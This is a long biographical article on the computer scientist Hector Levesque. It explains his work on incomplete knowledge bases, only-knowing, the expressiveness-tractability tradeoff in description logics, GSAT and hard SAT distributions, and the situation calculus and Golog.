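# Hector Levesque: career, research and honours in knowledge representation

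## Student years in Toronto and the logic of incomplete knowledge

Hector Levesque (born 1951) is a Canadian computer scientist who spent his career on knowledge representation and reasoning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) concerned with representing a system's knowledge in symbols and deriving further conclusions from it. He took all his degrees at the University of Toronto, worked for a few years at the Fairchild Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence Research in Palo Alto, California, and then taught at Toronto from 1984 until he retired in 2014. He first studied what is known, given the contents of a knowledge base, and later studied how much computation reasoning requires, how knowledge guides action and what counts as intelligent behaviour.

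The University of Toronto's *Biography of Hector Levesque* dates his BSc to 1975, his MSc to 1977 and his PhD to 1981. John Mylopoulos supervised his doctoral thesis, "A Formal Treatment of Incomplete Knowledge Bases", which dealt with how to query a system whose knowledge has gaps and how to fill those gaps without corrupting the existing knowledge. Levesque kept returning to the subject, and the second edition of his book on it came out in 2022, eight years after he retired.

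### Knowledge bases and logical consequence

A knowledge base (KB) is the stored collection of sentences that a system takes to be true. Many programs behave sensibly without one. *Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*, a 2004 textbook that Levesque wrote with his long-time American collaborator Ronald Brachman, compares two tiny programs that print the colours of things. The first contains a direct instruction to print that grass is green if the question is about grass. The second stores the facts that grass is made of vegetation and that vegetation is green, along with a rule that a thing has the colour of what it is made of, and works out the answer. Both programs print the same output, including the mistake that the sky is yellow, but only the second has a KB. Correcting its one stored sentence about the sky also fixes the mistake in every routine that uses colours.

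The gain is largest when nobody can list in advance the uses of a piece of knowledge. For example, someone who reads that about half the population of Peru lives in the Andes remembers the fact without having a particular use for it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus disagreed that intelligence works this way, holding that novices reason from explicit knowledge while experts recognise a situation and react. Brachman and Levesque concede that they have no definitive answer to him and rest their case on open-ended tasks.

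The sentences in a KB must be written in a language with exact meanings. The usual starting point is first-order logic, which Gottlob Frege devised to formalise mathematical inference. This logic has names for objects (john), symbols for properties and relations (Teacher, On), the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and two quantifiers, ∀x ("for every x") and ∃x ("for some x"). For example, Teacher(john) means that John is a teacher, and ∃x Teacher(x) means that somebody is a teacher.

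An interpretation fixes which objects there are and what each symbol stands for, and so makes every sentence true or false. A sentence α is a logical consequence of a set of sentences S, or S entails α, when every interpretation that makes all of S true also makes α true. The lecture slides of Brachman and Levesque (2005) illustrate this with a stack of three blocks. The KB specifies that the top block is green and the bottom one is not, but it does not specify the colour of the middle one. It still entails that a green block is directly on top of a block that is not green, although it does not determine which pair of blocks this is. If the middle block is green, it sits on the bottom block, which is not green. If the middle block is not green, the green top block sits on it.

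### Asking a KB what it does not know

That KB is incomplete, meaning that it leaves some questions about the blocks unanswered. The answer to a question α is yes if the KB entails α, no if it entails the negation ¬α, and unknown otherwise. The answer to "Is the middle block green?" is unknown. Many ordinary databases avoid the third answer by convention, treating whatever they do not list as false. This works for a timetable, but in a medical KB, the lack of a recorded allergy should not be taken to mean that the patient has none.

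When a knowledge base (KB) can answer "unknown", what it knows can differ from what is true. First-order logic can express that something is true, but not that the KB knows it. Levesque addressed this problem in *The Interaction with Incomplete Knowledge Bases* (1981), a six-page paper from the year of his doctorate. He argued that an expert system that relies on an incomplete KB needs a language that can refer to both the application domain and the state of the KB. He therefore added an operator K, so that Kα means "the KB knows that α".

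Suppose a KB contains only the sentence Teacher(john) ∨ Teacher(mary), which means that John, Mary or both are teachers. Two similar-sounding questions then get different answers.

- ∃x Teacher(x), "is there a teacher?" The answer is yes.
- ∃x K Teacher(x), "is there a known teacher?" The answer is no, because the KB cannot name anyone who is certainly a teacher.

A program that has to telephone a teacher needs the answer to the second question. If the answer is no, the program can find more information before dialing.

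K is defined using possible worlds, each of which specifies whether every basic fact is true or false. The KB's state of knowledge is the set of all worlds compatible with what it contains, and Kα is true when α is true in every world of that set. In the example, John is the only teacher of the two in some worlds, Mary is in others, and both are teachers in the rest. Every world contains a teacher, so K∃x Teacher(x) is true, but no single person is a teacher in all of them, so ∃x K Teacher(x) is false. The order of K and ∃ therefore distinguishes knowing that there is a teacher from knowing who it is. If the KB had complete knowledge, the set would contain only one world and K would be redundant.

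A KB can always answer questions that are wholly about its own knowledge, because K obeys two rules of introspection. If the KB knows α, it knows that it knows α, and if it does not know α, it knows that it does not. For example, a KB may not know whether Mary teaches, but it always knows whether it knows that she does.

Motta (2002), in *The logic of knowledge bases*, a review of the book of that name by Levesque and Gerhard Lakemeyer, pointed out that the "knows" operator really describes belief, since the actual world need not be among those the KB allows. A KB that contains a false sentence therefore "knows" something false.

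### Telling a KB about its own ignorance

Putting facts into the KB with the richer language is harder than getting answers out. Take a KB that knows of exactly one teacher, John, and suppose a user tells it that there is a teacher it does not know about:

∃x [Teacher(x) ∧ ¬K Teacher(x)]

The user has told the KB that John is not the only teacher. But the sentence also contains the phrase "does not know", and what the KB knows will change as the user adds facts. Suppose the user then says that Jim is a teacher, and later that John and Jim are the only two. If the KB had stored the first sentence word for word, that sentence would now require a teacher who is neither John nor Jim, and the KB would be inconsistent even though the user never said anything false.

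The remedy is to work out the K part at the moment of telling. At that moment the known teachers are John and nobody else, so "K Teacher(x)" amounts to "x = john". The system makes the substitution and stores

∃x [Teacher(x) ∧ x ≠ john]

that is, some teacher is not John. The operator has gone. When the news about Jim arrives, he fits the description and the KB stays consistent.

The same procedure works in general. It starts with an innermost K, finds the individuals for which the KB entails the formula under it, and replaces the K and that formula with a statement of which individuals those are. There may be infinitely many known instances. If a KB holds that everybody except possibly John is a teacher, for example, no finite list will cover the known teachers. But a finite KB mentions only finitely many names, and all the names that appear in neither the KB nor the formula behave alike,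 so testing one of them is enough. In this example, "K Teacher(x)" becomes "x ≠ john".

Levesque's article *Foundations of a functional approach to knowledge representation* (1984) presents as its major technical result a theorem that a KB that accepts sentences about its own knowledge can still keep everything it learns in first-order terms. This is far from obvious, because there are vastly more sets of possible worlds than finite lists of sentences, so telling a KB something with a K in it might have left it in a state that no such list could describe. A designer can therefore offer the richer language at the interface and store the knowledge in first-order logic, which, as Motta observed in praising the later version of the result, logicians understand much better than logics with operators like K. However, every step of the translation requires determining what the KB entails, and no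 algorithm can do this for all first-order KBs, so finding the right sentence to store may take arbitrarily long or never finish, even though the theorem guarantees that it exists.

The article also defined a KB by what a user can ask it and tell it, whereas designers of the time tended to describe their systems by the structures inside them, such as networks of linked concepts or record-like frames. Levesque left those structures to the implementer, much as a programmer can use a stack without knowing how another programmer stored it. In terms of possible worlds, "ask" checks whether a sentence is true in every world in the current set. "Tell" removes every world in which the new sentence is false, interpreting each K in the sentence using the set as it stood before the removal.

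These definitions imply that a sentence can be worth asking a KB about but not worth telling it, a difference that Levesque (1984) drew out in the book chapter *The Logic of Incomplete Knowledge Bases*. Asking a KB whether it knows that Mary teaches is sensible, but telling it that it knows this is pointless. If the sentence is true, nothing changes, and if it is false, every possible world is ruled out and the KB becomes contradictory. According to the biographical note in Brachman and Levesque's textbook, the tell-and-ask interface originated in Levesque's doctoral thesis and is widely used.

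### Only-knowing

All the examples so far tacitly assume that the KB has no information beyond its sentences. Without that assumption, we could not conclude that the KB does not know whether Mary teaches. The operator K cannot express this assumption. If Kp is true, K(p ∧ q) may be true as well, so nothing follows from "the KB knows p" about what it does not know.

In *All I know* (1990) Levesque brought the assumption into the language with a second operator, O. Oα means that α is all the KB knows. Write e for the set of worlds that makes up the state of knowledge. Then the two truth conditions are:

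- Kα is true when every world in e makes α true.
- Oα is true when a world is in e if and only if it makes α true.

Any K inside α refers to the same e in both cases. The only difference is the "if and only if". K requires every world in e to satisfy α, and O also requires e to include every world that satisfies α. A larger set of worlds means less knowledge, so under O the KB knows α and as little else as possible.

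With two basic facts, p and q, there are four possible worlds. Op is true of exactly one set of worlds, the two where p holds. Since q is true in one and false in the other, the KB knows neither q nor its negation. Kp is true of that set too, but also of the smaller set containing only the world where both facts hold, and there the KB knows q. Lakemeyer (2013) gives an everyday example in the slides for the talk *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing*: if all I know is that George's father is a teacher, then I know that someone is a teacher, but not who. If I know that George's father is a teacher but this may not be all I know, it no longer follows that I don't know who is a teacher, because I may also know who George's father is.

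These conclusions about ignorance can also be proved. Levesque split O into two parts, K for "knows at least" and a further operator N for the worlds outside e. Nα is true when α is true in every world that the KB rules out, and Oα is Kα together with N¬α. The characteristic axiom says that if α is a sentence without these operators and can be false, Nα and Kα cannot both be true. This holds because some world makes α false, and that world is either inside e, which makes Kα false, or outside it, which makes Nα false. Suppose that p is all the KB knows, but that it also knows q. Then it knows the weaker sentence "q or not p". Op also implies N¬p, which implies N of the same weaker sentence. But "q or not p" can be false, so the axiom rules out this combination, and the KB therefore does not know q.

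Other logicians were attracted by the link with default reasoning, in which one draws a conclusion when there is no evidence against it and withdraws it if such evidence appears. In the standard example, all a KB knows is that Tweety is a bird and that any bird flies unless the KB knows that it does not. It follows that the KB believes Tweety flies. If the KB knew that Tweety does not fly, the default would not apply to Tweety, and nothing else in the KB bears on whether Tweety flies. Since O admits every world compatible with the sentences, it would admit some in which Tweety flies, which contradicts the assumption that the KB knows otherwise. So the KB lacks that knowledge, the default applies, and Tweety flies in every world that O admits.

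If the KB later learns that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, it no longer concludes that Tweety flies. This breaks no law of logic, because the sentence after O has changed. Earlier accounts of such reasoning needed special properties of whole sets of sentences. In *All I Know*, the abridged report that preceded the full article, Levesque set out to use only the classical notions of satisfiability, validity and implication. He also tied the result to Robert Moore's autoepistemic logic, which describes the beliefs of an ideal agent who reflects on its own beliefs. Moore's theory may allow several stable sets of belief, called expansions, for the same premises. Only-knowing the premises implies exactly the beliefs that all of those expansions share.

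Levesque's axioms are complete only when the language has no quantifiers. The characteristic axiom depends on whether a sentence is consistent, which no algorithm can decide in first-order logic. In *Multi-Agent Only Knowing*, which first appeared in 2001, Halpern and Lakemeyer (2018) note a proof that the first-order axioms are incomplete.

A second difficulty arose with more than one agent. In a sentence such as "All that Alice knows is that Bob knows only such-and-such", what Alice considers possible includes states of Bob's mind as well as states of the world, and it proved hard to build a model with enough of these states. In Lakemeyer's first attempt, in 1993, it was a law of logic that Alice's entire knowledge could never be that Bob does not only-know p. *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited* (2010) objects that Bob might honestly tell her so. Lakemeyer and Vaishak Belle fixed the problem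 by describing Alice's state as a set of pairs, each made up of a world and a state for Bob. Bob's state is built in the same way, down to whatever finite depth the sentence requires.

### The book with Gerhard Lakemeyer, and a limit

Levesque's main partner in this work was Lakemeyer, who became a professor at RWTH Aachen University in Germany. *The logic of knowledge bases* (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2000) brought the work together, from the K operator and tell and ask through the representation theorem to only-knowing. *Only-Knowing* (Lakemeyer and Levesque, 2005) extended the account beyond Moore's theory to cover default logic, a rival formalism developed by Levesque's Toronto colleague Ray Reiter. The book's second edition (Levesque and Lakemeyer, 2022) added further results on defaults, action and change, and tractable reasoning, whose running time grows only polynomially with problem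 size.

Motta thought the first edition an excellent book but had two reservations. The book treats the content of a knowledge base as independent of any task, and a sizeable school of AI researchers denied that this is possible, arguing that an engineer has to shape knowledge, its notation and its retrieval around the task. He also found no link to working systems. None of the 143 references seemed to him to concern an application, and most of the examples were toy cases like Tweety the bird. The second criticism describes the book fairly, though Levesque and Lakemeyer had set out only to explain what a knowledge base knows, not how to build a system around one.

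The more serious limit is internal to the logic, which treats a KB as knowing every logical consequence of what it holds, however long the proof. This is because if α and "if α then β" are true in every world of a set, β is too. A KB that holds a few axioms of arithmetic therefore "knows" all the theorems that follow from them, including those that no mathematician has found. If two of its sentences contradict each other, no world remains, and it "knows" everything. Logicians call this logical omniscience. No person has it, and no program can, since no algorithm decides first-order entailment. Levesque told Ulrich Furbach in an interview that formal logic is "a simple normative theory that explains a lot", but too simplistic to account for the limitations of human reasoning (Furbach (2019), in *Interview with Professor Hector Levesque, University of Toronto*). His logic of explicit belief,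 which he published in 1984, drops the assumption of unlimited inference.

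## The Fairchild laboratory, Ronald Brachman and the cost of reasoning

After his doctorate Levesque joined the Fairchild Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence Research in Palo Alto, which had opened in October 1980. The laboratory belonged to Fairchild Camera and Instrument Corporation, a semiconductor company owned by Schlumberger, which sells measurements and other services to the oil industry. Smith, Schoen and Tenenbaum, in *Early AI Applications at Schlumberger* (2022), trace Schlumberger's interest in AI to the first useful expert systems, such as Prospector, for mineral exploration, and MYCIN, which helped doctors choose drugs for infections. In 1985 the laboratory's staff became the core of a new organisation, Schlumberger Palo Alto Research. Levesque had left for Toronto the year before.

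In *Research at Fairchild* (1983), Brachman described projects on speech, vision and computer architecture, and listed himself as the contact for knowledge representation. His group was building a system with one part for the technical terms of a field and another for beliefs about the world. The system became KRYPTON, which Brachman designed with Richard Fikes and Levesque.

First-order logic writes a definition, such as "A brother is a male sibling", as the same kind of sentence as a fact, such as "Henry's friends are Bill's cousins". KRYPTON kept definitions in a terminological part (the TBox) and facts in an assertional part (the ABox). The ABox used full first-order logic and a theorem prover, while the TBox used a small description language with its own reasoning method. The theorem prover could have handled the definitions too, but much less efficiently.

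### One operator too many

The main job of the TBox was to work out subsumption. One description subsumes another when everything that fits the second must also fit the first, purely because of how the two are built. "Person with at least two children", for example, subsumes "person with at least three male children". Brachman and Levesque (1984), in *The Tractability of Subsumption in Frame-Based Description Languages*, asked how long a computer needs to detect this, and compared two small languages. The smaller one, FL⁻, starts from simple terms such as "person" and "doctor" and has three operators:

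- (AND c₁ … cₙ) describes things that fit all of the descriptions c₁ to cₙ.
- (ALL r c) describes things whose every r is a c. (ALL child doctor) fits anyone whose children are all doctors, including anyone without children.
- (SOME r) describes things that have at least one r.

The larger language, FL, adds one operator, (RESTR r c), which narrows a role to fillers of a certain type. For example, (RESTR child male) means "son".

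Brachman and Levesque defined subsumption precisely using a function E that assigns a set of individuals to every description and a set of pairs to every role. The operators constrain E. For example, E[(RESTR r c)] is the set of pairs (x, y) in E[r] for which y is in E[c]. Description a subsumes description b if E[b] is a subset of E[a] for every domain and every such function E.

In FL⁻ the test is easy. The algorithm removes nested ANDs and merges all the ALL-descriptions that concern the same role. It then looks in b for a match for each component of a. A simple term or a SOME must have an identical match. A component (ALL r x) must have a match (ALL r y) such that x subsumes y, which the algorithm checks by calling itself. The running time grows with the square of the length of the descriptions.

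This matching no longer suffices in FL, as their worked pair shows:

d₁ = (AND person (ALL child doctor))

d₂ = (AND (AND person (ALL child rich)) (AND male (ALL (RESTR child rich) (AND doctor (SOME (RESTR specialty surgery))))))

The description d₁ fits a person whose children are all doctors. The description d₂ fits a male person whose children are all rich and whose rich children are all doctors with a specialty in surgery. Since all the children are rich, all of them are doctors, so d₁ subsumes d₂. The requirement that all the children be doctors follows only from two components of d₂ taken together.

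This pair is still easy, but longer descriptions can require a search through many combinations. FL has no operators for "or" and "not", yet (ALL (RESTR child rich) doctor) amounts to "every child is either not rich or a doctor". Brachman and Levesque used this to translate propositional logic, which joins simple statements p, q and so on with "and", "or" and "not", into FL. Take the clause "p or not q", which is false only when p is false and q is true. It becomes

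(AND (ALL (RESTR R p) A) (SOME (RESTR R q)))

In words, every R that is a p is an A, and some R is a q. For a thing with no R of type A, a letter counts as true if the thing has an R of the type named by that letter. The description then fits the thing exactly when p is false and q is true, which is when the clause is false. Another layer of ALL and RESTR combines the clauses of a whole sentence, so a sentence α implies a sentence β exactly when the translation of β subsumes the translation of α.

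A fast algorithm for subsumption in FL would therefore also give fast algorithms for implication and for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false makes a formula true. This is because a formula implies the contradiction "p and not p" exactly when no assignment satisfies it. SAT is NP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "yes" answers are quick to check, and its complement, unsatisfiability, is coNP-complete. The 1984 paper calls subsumption in FL coNP-complete too, but the 1985 revision uses the weaker term "coNP-hard" (at least as hard as every problem in coNP), which is all that the translation proves.

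In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a restricted form of SAT needs exponential time. The proof was machine-checked, and Lance Fortnow discussed it in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). The coNP-hardness result still stands. P versus NP, the question of whether SAT has a polynomial-time algorithm, remains open, and nobody has a polynomial-time algorithm for subsumption in FL.

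Brachman and Levesque wrote of a "computational cliff" and warned that intuition is a poor guide to where it lies. They reported that FL⁻ stays tractable with two additions that look more likely than RESTR to make it intractable, one for minimum numbers and one for chains of roles. Together these can express "a person with at least two grandchildren".

### What a language can leave unsaid

Levesque had already presented the general argument at a Canadian conference in May 1984. Levesque and Brachman (1985) combined it with the subsumption result in *A Fundamental Tradeoff in Knowledge Representation and Reasoning*. They argue that the more a language can express, the harder it is to reason with correctly. Mathematicians need first-order logic to talk about infinite collections, but most knowledge bases describe finite ones, where the logic's power is mainly useful for handling missing information.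 In their view, the main benefit of a more expressive language is that its users can leave more details open. For example, "Bill or George is a parent of Sue" doesn't specify which of them is her parent.

Levesque and Brachman considered stopping the theorem prover after a fixed time and answering "unknown". This guarantees an answer, but the answer then depends on the speed and tactics of a particular program as well as the meaning of the system's sentences. They preferred to restrict the language so that the system can derive everything its sentences imply.

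Levesque and Brachman argued that coNP-hardness matters for some systems even though it concerns the worst case, which a program may rarely meet. They accepted that this rarity was enough for a mathematician who is willing to wait months for a proof. But a robot that has to know where its umbrella is before it goes out cannot wait for a subroutine that may never return. They also objected that nobody seemed able to characterise an "average" case, so a designer could promise only that the system would probably work.

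Doyle and Patil (1991), in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation*, thought this far too strict. They pointed out that people do not fire a worker for a single late answer, and that a robot could interrupt a slow query. They judged an answer by its expected usefulness, of which computing time is only one part. They also listed ordinary concepts that the restricted languages could not define. In the United States, for example, a legally employable person must be of employable age and be either a citizen or a legal immigrant, but the languages had no "or". Users had to enter such a concept as a primitive, a name without a definition, so the system could do little with it.

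Doyle and Patil's practical evidence came from NIKL, a relative of KRYPTON. Its algorithm for placing new concepts in a hierarchy takes exponential time in the worst case, but it ran quickly in practice because so many concepts were primitives that it had little to compare. By their own account, many of these concepts were primitives only because the language could not define them, so some of the speed came from the restriction they opposed, which weakens the evidence. Their argument about usefulness does not depend on NIKL, however, and it holds up well for any application that can tolerate an occasional delay.

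The languages in this tradition are now called description logics, and the reference article *Frame-Based Systems* dates the extensive study of their complexity from the 1984 paper. Brachman's later system CLASSIC, at AT&T, kept to a fairly small language, while the description logics behind OWL, the standard language for defining terms on the web, include "or" and "not". Reasoning in these larger logics can take extremely long in the worst case, but optimised programs handle many real vocabularies well. The 2009 version of OWL also offers smaller sublanguages for users who need guaranteed polynomial-time reasoning.

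### Believing less than everything that follows

One way to reduce the computation that reasoning requires is to restrict the language. Another is to keep the language and weaken what counts as believing something. Levesque (1984) took the second approach in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, which separates what an agent actually holds, Bα, from everything that follows from it, Lα. Implicit belief, L, uses ordinary possible worlds. Explicit belief, B, uses "situations", which can be partial, leaving some sentences neither true nor false, or incoherent, making some sentences both. Bα holds when α is true in every situation that the agent considers possible.

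A partial situation that makes p neither true nor false does not make "p or not p" true, so an agent can fail to believe even this simple tautology. Incoherent situations allow an agent to believe p and "if p then q" without believing q. Suppose the agent considers a situation possible in which p is both true and false, while q is not true. "If p then q" is true in that situation because it amounts to "not p or q", and "not p" is true. The drawback is that an agent can also explicitly believe "p and not p".

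The gain in computing time is large for sentences in clause form, meaning "or" statements joined by "and". In a situation, the truth of p does not affect the truth of "not p", so a program can treat them as two unrelated symbols. Explicit belief in α then guarantees explicit belief in β exactly when every clause of β contains all the symbols of some clause of α. For example, an agent that believes "p or q" and "not q or r" must also believe "p or q or s". It need not believe "p or r", which follows classically but requires considering the two cases for q. Comparing clauses takes polynomial time, whereas deciding whether β follows classically from α is coNP-complete. The advantage shrinks for sentences in other forms, since converting them into clauses can make them exponentially longer.

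In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) extended Levesque's logic to several agents and to beliefs about beliefs, and proposed alternatives to it. In the journal version, Fagin and Halpern (1988) pointed out that Levesque's agents believe every tautology whose basic statements they are aware of, where being aware of a statement p means believing "p or not p". This includes tautologies that a human would need years to recognise. Real reasoners also fail because they run out of time, which the logic does not model.

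In one of Fagin and Halpern's alternatives, an agent explicitly believes whatever it implicitly believes and is aware of, where awareness can cover any set of sentences. Such an agent may believe "p and q" but not "q and p". This approach can describe any pattern of limited reasoning but doesn't explain it, because the modeller chooses the set. Their logic of local reasoning instead divides an agent into "frames of mind", so it can believe p in one and "not p" in another without believing both together. Levesque's original version also lacked quantifiers, which Lakemeyer added in 1991, according to the overview *Levesque – belief and awareness* (1994).

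The belief paper received a Classic Paper award from the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in 2004. The association had also given best paper awards to two of Levesque's papers in 1984, according to the University of Toronto.

### The 1985 award and vivid knowledge

In 1985 Levesque received the Computers and Thought Award, which the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) gives to outstanding young scientists. He seems to have been the first winner based outside the United States. The University of Toronto biography calls him the first non-American to receive the award, which is wrong if it refers to nationality, because David Marr, who won in 1979 (IJCAI 2001), was British. Marr worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the other earlier winners also worked in the United States.

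Levesque's award lecture became the article *Making Believers out of Computers* (1986), about what he called "vivid" knowledge, which a system can look up without having to deduce it. A vivid knowledge base has one symbol for each object of interest and one stored connection for each relation that holds between objects, much as a map has one dot for each town. Like a map, it cannot express that a river runs through one of two distant towns without showing which one.

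Levesque and Brachman had described the same contrast the year before with a table of university courses. The table lists two computer science courses, csc248 and csc373. A program that counts the rows answers "two", which is right provided that different names stand for different courses and the table is complete. If the university also offers csc148 or csc149 or both in computer science, but csc373 is the department's only course with an odd number, then there are three courses, because csc149 is ruled out and the third must be csc148. A program cannot get this answer by counting rows, because the table cannot store the "or".

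A system could do this reasoning once, when the information arrives, and add csc148 to the table. Later questions would then take little computation to answer. But often the information does not determine what to add, and the system must guess or leave something out. Levesque and Brachman suspected that people are in much the same position. They thought that someone reading a geography book copes poorly with "either … or" statements, and that people reason from very incomplete knowledge only by switching into a special mode for logic puzzles. They offered this as an impression, without experiments.

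### Where the hard problems are

In 1992 Levesque returned to the question of what a typical case looks like, this time with experiments. In *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992) noted that AI researchers disagreed fundamentally about what NP-hardness implies in practice. Doyle and Patil, for instance, had cited a proof that satisfiability takes only polynomial time on average, but the average depends on how one generates the formulas, and some methods produce almost only easy ones.

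Mitchell and colleagues used random 3-SAT, in which each clause contains three variables picked at random, each negated with probability one half. They varied the ratio of clauses to variables and measured the work done by the Davis–Putnam procedure, which sets variables one at a time and backtracks when it hits a contradiction. The procedure finishes quickly when there are few clauses, because many assignments work, and when there are very many, because contradictions turn up early. The difficulty peaks in between, at about 4.3 clauses per variable, or roughly 860 clauses for 200 variables, and near this point about half of the formulas are satisfiable. Crawford and Auton (1996) charted the difficulty of 200-variable formulas across the same range of ratios, in experiments that used several million problems.

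The hard formulas made a good test for a new method. Selman, Levesque and Mitchell (1992), in *A New Method for Solving Hard Satisfiability Problems*, introduced GSAT, a greedy local search. It works as follows:

1. Set every variable to true or false at random.
2. If all clauses are true, return the assignment and stop.
3. Otherwise, count for each variable how many clauses would be false if its value changed.
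4. Change the variable that leaves the fewest false clauses, choosing at random between ties, and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of changes, start again from a new random assignment. After a fixed number of starts, give up.

For example, GSAT might be given the clauses "not p", "p or q" and "p or r", and start with p true and q and r false. Only "not p" is then false. Changing p would make the other two clauses false, so GSAT changes q or r, although neither change reduces the number of false clauses. Once q and r are both true, it can change p and satisfy all three clauses. GSAT spends much of its time on such sideways moves. A program that accepted only improvements would have stopped at the start.

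The Davis–Putnam procedure took 4.7 hours on average to solve satisfiable formulas with 140 variables from the hard region, while GSAT took 14 seconds. GSAT also solved formulas with 500 variables in about 1.6 hours. It worked on more structured problems too, such as colouring a graph or placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another.

However, GSAT can never show that a formula has no solution, because when it fails to find one, it may have missed one that exists. A KB entails a sentence if no assignment makes the KB true and the sentence false, so GSAT can refute an entailment by finding such an assignment but cannot prove that an entailment holds. Selman and colleagues therefore suggested recasting reasoning tasks, which researchers had traditionally treated as searches for a proof, as searches for a model, an assignment that satisfies the formula. Proving that no solution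 exists still took much more computing time. In 2003, one of the best programs for this needed about 25 days of computing time for a single hard random formula with 700 variables.

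## Professor in Toronto: knowledge, action and intention

Levesque joined the Toronto faculty in 1984 and stayed for thirty years. He was also a fellow of the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research until 1995, according to the University of Toronto. Alongside his work on tractable languages and SAT, he studied how an agent's knowledge should guide its actions. With Ray Reiter, who had devised default logic, he ran the university's group in cognitive robotics, the study of how robots can use explicit knowledge and reasoning to decide what to do. Richard Scherl, who worked with both of them and later taught at Monmouth University, described the "Toronto approach" in lecture slides as a theory of agents that know only part of a changing world and must also decide when to look and what to look for.

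### The situation calculus and the frame problem

The group wrote its theories in the situation calculus, a logical language that John McCarthy had introduced in the 1960s for describing actions. A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For example, do(close, do(enter, S₀)) is the situation after a robot enters a room and then closes the door. Facts that can change, called fluents, take a situation as an argument, so Open(s) means that the door is open in s. Poss(a, s) means that action a is possible in s. A sequence of actions is executable if the KB entails that each action is possible after the earlier ones.

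The frame problem is the difficulty of specifying everything that an action leaves unchanged. A designer can easily write that opening a door makes it open and closing it makes it not open, but these two sentences do not imply that an open door stays open when a robot paints a wall. The designer could add a sentence for every action and each fluent it leaves unchanged, but 100 actions and 100 fluents would require nearly 10,000 such sentences.

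Reiter published a solution in 1991. For each fluent, the designer lists every action that makes it true and every action that makes it false, and assumes that the lists are complete. A single sentence, called a successor state axiom, then covers both change and the lack of it:

Open(do(a, s)) ≡ a = open ∨ (Open(s) ∧ a ≠ close)

In words, the door is open after an action exactly when the action opened it, or when it was already open and the action did not close it. Painting neither opens nor closes the door, so it leaves the door as it was. A hundred fluents need only a hundred such axioms. The axioms also let a program answer questions about the future by working backwards. To find out whether the door will be open after the robot enters and paints, the program replaces the question with one about the situation before the painting, then with one about the situation before the entering, and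 finally queries the KB about S₀.

Because the lists are assumed to be complete, the designer must foresee indirect effects as well. In an example from a lecture at the University of New South Wales, a moving bus also moves its passengers, so the axiom for a passenger's position has to mention the bus. According to Brachman and Levesque's course slides, the basic calculus also cannot express how long an action takes, simultaneous actions, continuous movement or actions made up of other actions.

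### Actions that change what the agent knows

Reiter's axioms describe changes in the world, but looking at a door changes only what the robot knows about it. Scherl and Levesque added such actions to the situation calculus in *The Frame Problem and Knowledge-Producing Actions* (1993), and their *Knowledge, Action, and the Frame Problem* (2003) gave the full account. They built on Robert Moore's idea of using situations as the possible worlds in a logic of knowledge. The agent in situation s considers certain situations s′ possible and, as with the operator K, knows whatever is true in all of them.

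Scherl and Levesque treated this relation between situations as one more fluent and gave it its own successor state axiom. Suppose the agent does action a in situation s. Afterwards it considers possible every situation do(a, s′) for which two conditions hold:

- The agent considered s′ possible before the action.
- If a senses whether some fluent is true, that fluent has the same truth value in s′ as in s.

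For example, a robot in a corridor does not know whether the door is open or whether the light in the room behind it is on, so it considers four situations possible. In fact, the door is open and the light is on, so the robot is in s₁. It then senses the door.

| Situation | Door | Light | After sensing the door |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₁ | open | on | do(sense, s₁) is possible |
| s₂ | open | off | do(sense, s₂) is possible |
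| s₃ | closed | on | ruled out |
| s₄ | closed | off | ruled out |

The door is open in both remaining situations, so the robot now knows that the door is open. The light is on in one and off in the other, so the robot still does not know whether the light is on. If the robot then closes the door, the second condition does not apply, and each situation is replaced by the one that results from closing the door. The door is closed in both resulting situations, so the robot knows that it is closed without looking again. The same axiom therefore solves the frame problem for knowledge. The agent forgets nothing that is still true, and it learns only from its sensing and the known effects of its actions.

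In this account, sensors are always accurate. If a sensor could report an open door as closed, the robot would have to decide how much to trust the reading. Later extensions allow for this by attaching probabilities to the situations. The robot also knows the effects of all its actions, because every situation it considers possible obeys the same axioms. So the account cannot describe a robot that sees a button but does not know that pressing it opens the door.

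According to the University of São Paulo lecture *Belief Change in the Situation Calculus* (2004), Levesque added a predicate in 1996 that is true when an action's sensor would return the value 1. One general axiom could then cover every sensor. Sensing also raised the question of what counts as a plan. Lespérance, Levesque and colleagues (2000) pointed out that a plan for an agent that learns as it goes must at least contain conditions, such as "if the door is closed, open it". A robot can follow that instruction only if it knows by then whether the door is closed.

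### GOLOG

A robot could in principle find its own plan from a goal and the axioms for its actions, but De Giacomo, Lespérance and Levesque (2000) warned that this may require too much computation in all but simple settings. The Toronto group's alternative was a programming language called Golog. Levesque, Reiter and colleagues (1997, *Golog*) proposed it for controlling robots and industrial processes, for software agents and for simulation. Lespérance (2024, *Golog & ConGolog*) explains that the name stands for "AlGOl in LOGic", after the early programming language Algol.

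A GOLOG program can contain the usual sequences, conditions and loops, but its basic steps are actions in the situation calculus. The programmer supplies axioms for when each action is possible, what it changes and what is true at the start. The interpreter uses these axioms to keep track of the state of the world. Only the single actions need their own axioms because, as Lespérance, Levesque and Reiter note, compound actions inherit the solution to the frame problem.

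The programmer can also leave choices open, with instructions such as "do this or that", "pick some x" or "repeat any number of times". Most useful programs fall between an ordinary program, which has no open choices, and one that consists only of "do any actions until the goal is true". The latter is a planning problem, with all the computation that planning requires.

The usual example is an elevator, whose program might read as follows:

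1. While any call button is on, pick a floor n whose button is on. Go to n, turn off the button, open the door and close it.
2. When no button is on, go to floor 0 and open the door.

"Go to n" is a choice between staying put, up(n) and down(n), and the axioms allow up(n) only from a floor below n. Suppose the elevator is on floor 4 and people are waiting on floors 3 and 5. The interpreter might pick floor 3 first. It rejects up(3) as impossible, tries down(3) and continues until it has ten actions: down(3), turnoff(3), open, close, up(5), turnoff(5), open, close, down(0), open. In logical terms, it proves that there is a situation in which the program can end. Since a situation is a history of actions, the proof also gives the sequence of actions.

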